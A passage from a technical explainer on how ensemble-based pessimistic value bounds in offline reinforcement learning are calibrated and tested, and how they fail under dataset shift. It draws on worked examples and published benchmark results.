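3. Put a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, one needs at least 59 independent cases without a failure, or 400 cases with no more than 12.

The true value used in the comparison must be an option's average outcome, or a close estimate of it. Suppose an ensemble is a perfect posterior for that average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and single outcomes have noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 44% of single outcomes will fall below the lowest of ten members, but the average will do so only 9% of the time. If only single outcomes are available, the designer can add each member's predicted noise to its prediction before comparing, but this tests the predicted noise and the members' disagreement together.

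A rank histogram gives more detail by counting how many members are below the truth in each case. If the truth and the members are exchangeable, all $N+1$ counts are equally likely. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) lists the usual readings: a slope suggests bias, a U shape suggests too little spread, and a dome suggests too much. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, recommends merging bins when there are few cases. With 100 members and 200 cases, each unmerged bin would hold only about two cases on average.

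Even when the histogram is flat, the bound can fail too often in recognisable subsets of the cases. If the rule mostly chooses options from such a subset, it will be too optimistic more often than intended. The designer should therefore repeat the count on the cases the rule would have chosen.

If the bound fails too often, the held-out cases can also be used to calculate how far to lower it. With 99 cases, the correction is the 95th smallest value of the bound minus the true value, and this amount is subtracted from future bounds. If the next case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the corrected bound exceeds its true value with probability at most 5%, however bad the networks are. *UNIQ* (2026) uses this method, called conformal calibration, to set the degree of caution in offline reinforcement learning, and argues for using computing power for calibration instead of more critics.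 The guarantee is frequentist, but it holds on average over cases, not for each option separately.

Benchmarks come with a simulator, so researchers can check the bound for any action. For example, PhyB's estimates stayed below the true return throughout training on one simulated running task. Held-out records cover only actions that someone took, so they cannot show whether the bound holds for an untried action.

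## What happens to ensemble-based pessimism when the data shift?

A cautious bound can pass every test on held-out data and still fail in use, because held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data. Dataset shift is a difference between that distribution and the one encountered in use. An agent can cause such a shift itself by acting differently from whoever produced the training data.

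Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, test prediction methods under three kinds of shift:

- In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still leads to the same outcomes on average. An app that attracts more new users is an example.
- In an extrapolation, the new inputs lie outside the range of the training data, as when engineers predict the strength of old concrete from tests on young concrete.
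- In a conditional shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a sensor ages and the same reading comes to mean a different level of pollution.

### Measuring calibration

For a classifier, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

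$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{n_s}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_s-\text{confidence}_s\big|,$$

where $n_s$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $s$. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0=0.05$.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a useless classifier that predicts the overall class frequencies for every case can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). They therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, on which such a classifier can't get the best score.

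A low ECE doesn't show that a lower bound is valid. ECE counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike, but a lower bound fails only when it is too high. ECE also reflects the noise in individual outcomes, not only errors in the estimated average.

For numerical predictions, one can measure coverage directly. Another measure, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), sorts cases into bins by predicted standard deviation and compares the predicted standard deviation with the typical error in each bin. It divides the difference by the predicted standard deviation, so errors twice as large as predicted give an ENCE of 1.

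### How the members can all be wrong together

An ensemble's spread measures how much its members differ, which may have little to do with how far they are from the truth. If $e$ is the error of their average prediction and $D$ is the variance of their predictions, the members' average squared error is $e^2+D$. For example, if three members predict 9, 10 and 11 and the truth is 5, $e^2$ is 25 and $D$ is about 0.67. The members' standard deviation is then about 0.8, roughly a sixth of $e$.

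Members also often predict the noise in each outcome, and this could make up the difference. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) examines this using the identity above, and notes that if each predicted noise variance matched that member's squared error, the total would be $e^2+2D$, which is more than enough. But the ensembles in that work were overconfident on unseen data, so their noise predictions must have been too small there.

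*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that disagreement between ensemble members does not explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that ensemble members can share an error even without a shift. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly in one region, where the outcomes had almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated functions, made the members miss the curve there in the same way. The error raised the ensemble's estimate of the noise in the outcomes, but the members' disagreement stayed low. A rule that subtracts only the disagreement would have made almost no adjustment for this error.

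The ensemble's spread can also be too large, because it depends on the scale of the starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves for a linear model that the ratio of ensemble variance to posterior variance can take any positive value.

A pessimistic rule can go wrong away from the data. Suppose a log covers doses from 0 to 1, where the benefit equals the dose. Above 1, the benefit falls by one for each extra unit. Many common networks extrapolate in straight lines, so suppose each ensemble member predicts a benefit proportional to the dose. The slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. At a dose of 3, the predictions have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but the true benefit is −1.

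A rule that subtracts $k$ standard deviations gives dose $x$ the score

$$x-0.05\,k\,x=x\,(1-0.05k).$$

This rises with the dose whenever $k$ is below 20, so the rule picks the largest dose allowed. The penalty grows with distance from the data, but the shared error grows much faster.

### When error grows fivefold and spread twofold

Suppose that on familiar cases the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the ensemble's spread is also 1. Then a lower bound set at the ensemble's average minus 1.645 times its spread has its nominal coverage of 95%.

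After a shift, let the standard deviation of the errors rise to 5 and the spread to 2. The bound now subtracts 3.29, so it is too high whenever the ensemble overestimates by more than that:

$$P(\text{error}>3.29)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.29}{5}\right)=0.255.$$

The bound's true coverage is 74.5%, so it fails about five times as often as intended. Restoring 95% coverage would require subtracting 8.2, or 4.1 times the ensemble spread.

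Coverage is worse if most of the error is an overestimate shared by the ensemble members. Suppose the root-mean-square error is still 5, but it consists of an average overestimate of 4.58 and random variation with a standard deviation of 2. Coverage drops to 26%. If the ensemble instead underestimates by 4.58 on average, the bound almost never fails, although the root-mean-square error is the same.

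These figures are for a randomly chosen case, and a policy optimiser doesn't choose at random. Let a familiar option be known to be worth 10, and let ten unfamiliar options be worth 7 each. Their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 and mean zero, and the ensemble reports a spread of 2. The rules make the worse choice this often:

| Rule | Penalty on an unfamiliar option | Chance of picking one |
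|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 96% |
| Pessimistic, with the ensemble's spread | 3.3 | 67% |
| Pessimistic, with the correct spread | 8.2 | 12% |

Although the penalty is too small, it still helps, but much less than its nominal 95% level implies. It would help even less if there were a larger number of unfamiliar options, because one large overestimate is enough to make the rule choose badly.

Designers of offline reinforcement learning methods know that policies exploit such errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus for varied actions, partly to stop the policy from relying on one unfamiliar action with a high estimated value. *UNIQ* subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement about the next state, which makes the policy copy logged actions more closely where the members disagree. This penalty disappears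 when the members agree, even if their predictions are wrong.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift. Ovadia and colleagues compared an ordinary network with these alternatives:

- temperature scaling, which makes one network's probabilities more or less extreme by a factor fitted on held-out data
- dropout, which averages predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units
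- variational inference, which approximates a posterior over the weights
- versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the last layer
- ensembles of ten networks

They trained image classifiers on clean pictures from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then distorted the test pictures in 80 ways, using 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. A third test used records of online advertisements from the company Criteo, with some of the categories replaced at random. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset:

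| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew. On images, ensembles degraded least, and their advantage was clearest under strong corruption. Five members were enough for most of the gain, but doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce it. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on heavily corrupted ones, so a correction fitted before a shift may not work well after it.

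The ensemble was not the best method on every dataset. On the advertising data, its ECE was about the same as a single network's, although its Brier score was better at most levels of shift. On handwritten digits, variational inference did best, but it was hard to train on larger problems.

Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In a test on DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 new ones, its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time.

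### Realistic shifts

Artificial blur may be a poor guide to the shifts that occur in practice. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images came from, for example, a different scanner, region or population. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images.

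The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated under shift than the models trained from scratch. An additional test indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than model size. Combining three models improved calibration further, regardless of the calibration method.

For a single network, they recommend fitting the correction on held-out images plus about 10% as many images unrelated to the task. Pictures of textures helped even with medical scans. For an ensemble, they recommend starting from foundation models and applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging, as the unrelated images often made calibration worse. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images.

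In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested a form of pessimism in which a person handles the uncertain cases. Five networks each estimated the probability that a lump in the thyroid was malignant. If their estimates differed too much, or the average was intermediate, the system sent the case to a radiologist. Otherwise it suggested either a biopsy or no biopsy.

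The ECE rose from 0.0138 in cross-validation on the original collection of 5,000 images to 0.1899 on 614 images from another collection. At the setting chosen in advance for this external test, half the cases should have passed the disagreement check, but only 20.5% did. In total, the system sent 83.7% of the new images to a radiologist. The disagreement did signal that the images were unfamiliar, as a designer would want.

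But the suggestions for the cases that passed were also less reliable. At a more permissive setting used in both collections, 95% of the biopsy suggestions were for malignant lumps in the first collection and 62% in the second. Malignant lumps made up 71% of cases in the first collection and 38% in the second. By a rough calculation, that difference alone would lower the 95% to about 83%. The rest of the drop suggests that the networks were often confidently wrong about the same cases.

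Even on familiar images, the ensemble's average confidence ranked errors better than disagreement among its members did.

### Are ensembles better calibrated than single networks?

Most of this evidence favours ensembles, at least under shift. *ImmUQBench*, a benchmark for predicting immune responses to proteins, also reports that ensembles and most other uncertainty methods beat a single deterministic model, especially on unfamiliar data. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) reports an ENCE of 1.08 for an ensemble of ten temperature-forecasting models and 3.55 for a single model. These were decision-tree models, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. Even the ensemble's ENCE is poor, because a value above 1 means that in some bins the errors were more than twice the predicted standard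 deviation.

Roschewitz and colleagues cite Rahaman and Thiery, who found that ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members, and Wu and Gales, who explained why calibrated members need not form a calibrated ensemble. In the thyroid study, the ensemble's ECE on familiar images was 0.0138, compared with 0.0152 for an average single member, a difference within the margin of error.

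Separating familiar from shifted data resolves much of the conflict. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence can't exceed their average confidence. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the members' confidences average 0.8, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.6. If the members are calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident. After a shift, members are usually overconfident, so lowering the confidence improves calibration.

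Roschewitz and colleagues' results on ensembles fit this explanation. Calibrating the members before combining them gave better results under shift, while calibrating the finished ensemble usually gave better results on familiar images. For a pessimistic rule, some underconfidence on familiar cases is worth accepting for fewer failures on unfamiliar ones. Still, an ensemble can be better calibrated than a single network without providing a bound that holds 95% of the time.

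### Tests on numerical predictions

Value estimates are numbers, so regression tests are more relevant to pessimism than image classification. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. For each dataset they tested familiar cases, a soft shift in which the new cases overlapped with the training data, and a hard shift. The hard shifts were extrapolations in five datasets and conditional shifts in the other two. Nominal 95% intervals had these average coverages:

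| Method | Familiar | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, five members | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over functions, and the conformal methods use held-out cases to correct their intervals. None of these methods came close to 95% coverage under the hard shifts.

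The ensemble's intervals were still informative under the hard shifts. They were usually wider where the errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 between width and error size, but they understated how much larger the errors were. The ensemble's typical error rose from 5% of the outcome's range to 36%. In the soft shift, coverage averaged 91% but was only 81% in the worst subgroup.

These intervals are two-sided and concern single outcomes, so they don't directly give the failure rate of a lower bound on an average. Only 2.5% of outcomes should fall below a 95% interval. With 40% of outcomes outside the interval, 20% would fall below it if the misses were evenly split, and up to 40% would if the ensemble mostly overestimated.

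The type of shift mattered more than the method. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage averaged 46% in the extrapolations and 81% in the conditional shifts. One conditional shift involved an air-quality sensor calibrated before December. The ensemble's coverage was close to nominal on held-out hours from before December, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that its monthly coverage would fall to between 77% and 84% from December to March.

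*SteelAgent* (2026) reports a larger failure for conformal intervals for the strength of steel. When an entire data source was held out, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 37.6%. Coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0% across the tests, while average width ranged only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so width gave little indication of when the intervals would fail.

### Exact bounds fail too

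Neural networks are only partly to blame for this, because an exact Clopper–Pearson bound or a quantile of an exact posterior also assumes that the data come from the distribution that matters.

Suppose an option succeeds for 75% of experienced users and 25% of new ones. The log contains 100 independent trials from a population in which 80% of users are experienced, so the success rate in that population is 0.65. When the option is deployed, half the users are new, and the rate falls to 0.50. The 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound exceeds 0.50 after 59 or more successes, which happens in about 91% of datasets, so its coverage of the deployment rate is only about 9%. The 5% posterior quantile under a uniform prior exceeds 0.50 in exactly the same datasets.

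More data make this worse, because with 1,000 trials both bounds concentrate around 0.65 and are almost always above 0.50. The frequentist guarantee covers only the logged population. The conformal guarantee also fails, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones.

### What each repair assumes

Reweighting counts each logged case according to how common its type will be in use. In the example, each new user gets a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$ and each experienced user a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$. If the log contains exactly 20 new users, the effective sample size is

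$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{80\times0.625^2+20\times2.5^2}=64.$$

The estimate now targets the right rate, with about two thirds of the data's original precision. Reweighting assumes that the designer knows the new mix of users and that each type's success rate stays the same. It also requires enough overlap between the logged users and the new mix. With only two new users in the log, the effective sample size would be about 8, and with none, there would be no records of new users to reweight.

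Lawal and colleagues tested a conformal version that gives no finite interval if the weighted data can't support one. Under the soft shifts, the finite intervals covered 95% of outcomes. Under the hard shifts, the method gave no finite interval in 85% of cases on average, and in 98% when the shift was an extrapolation. That is the right response if someone else can make the decision. The method can't detect a conditional shift because it checks only the inputs. The few finite intervals it gave under hard shifts also weren't always reliable. On the concrete data, it gave them in 3% of hard-shift cases, and they covered 67% of the outcomes in those cases.

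Recalibration on data from the new setting does not require describing the shift in advance. In the numerical case above, multiplying the spread by 2.5 would restore 95% coverage. Since an ensemble's spread often ranks errors correctly, a few measured outcomes could help a lot. Recalibration assumes that later cases will resemble the new calibration cases. It also requires measured outcomes, which for an untried action means that someone must try it. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking coverage as outcomes arrive, but that detects a failure only after it has begun, which is too late if the first failure can be irreversible.

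A wider set of models makes the bound hold for a range of possible shifts. If new users may make up anything from 20% to 60% of the total, the worst-case success rate is 0.45. If they may make up any share, it falls to 0.25. If each user type's success rate may also change without limit, it falls to zero. The range is an assumption that can't be verified from the log.

The same problem can be hidden in a technical setting such as a Gaussian process's kernel, which determines how quickly the model's uncertainty grows away from the data. On data about ship engines at high speed, Lawal and colleagues found that one kernel gave 100% coverage with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel by its performance on familiar data reduced coverage to 80%. On data about heating in buildings, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods they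 tuned, improvement on familiar validation data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvement under hard shift.
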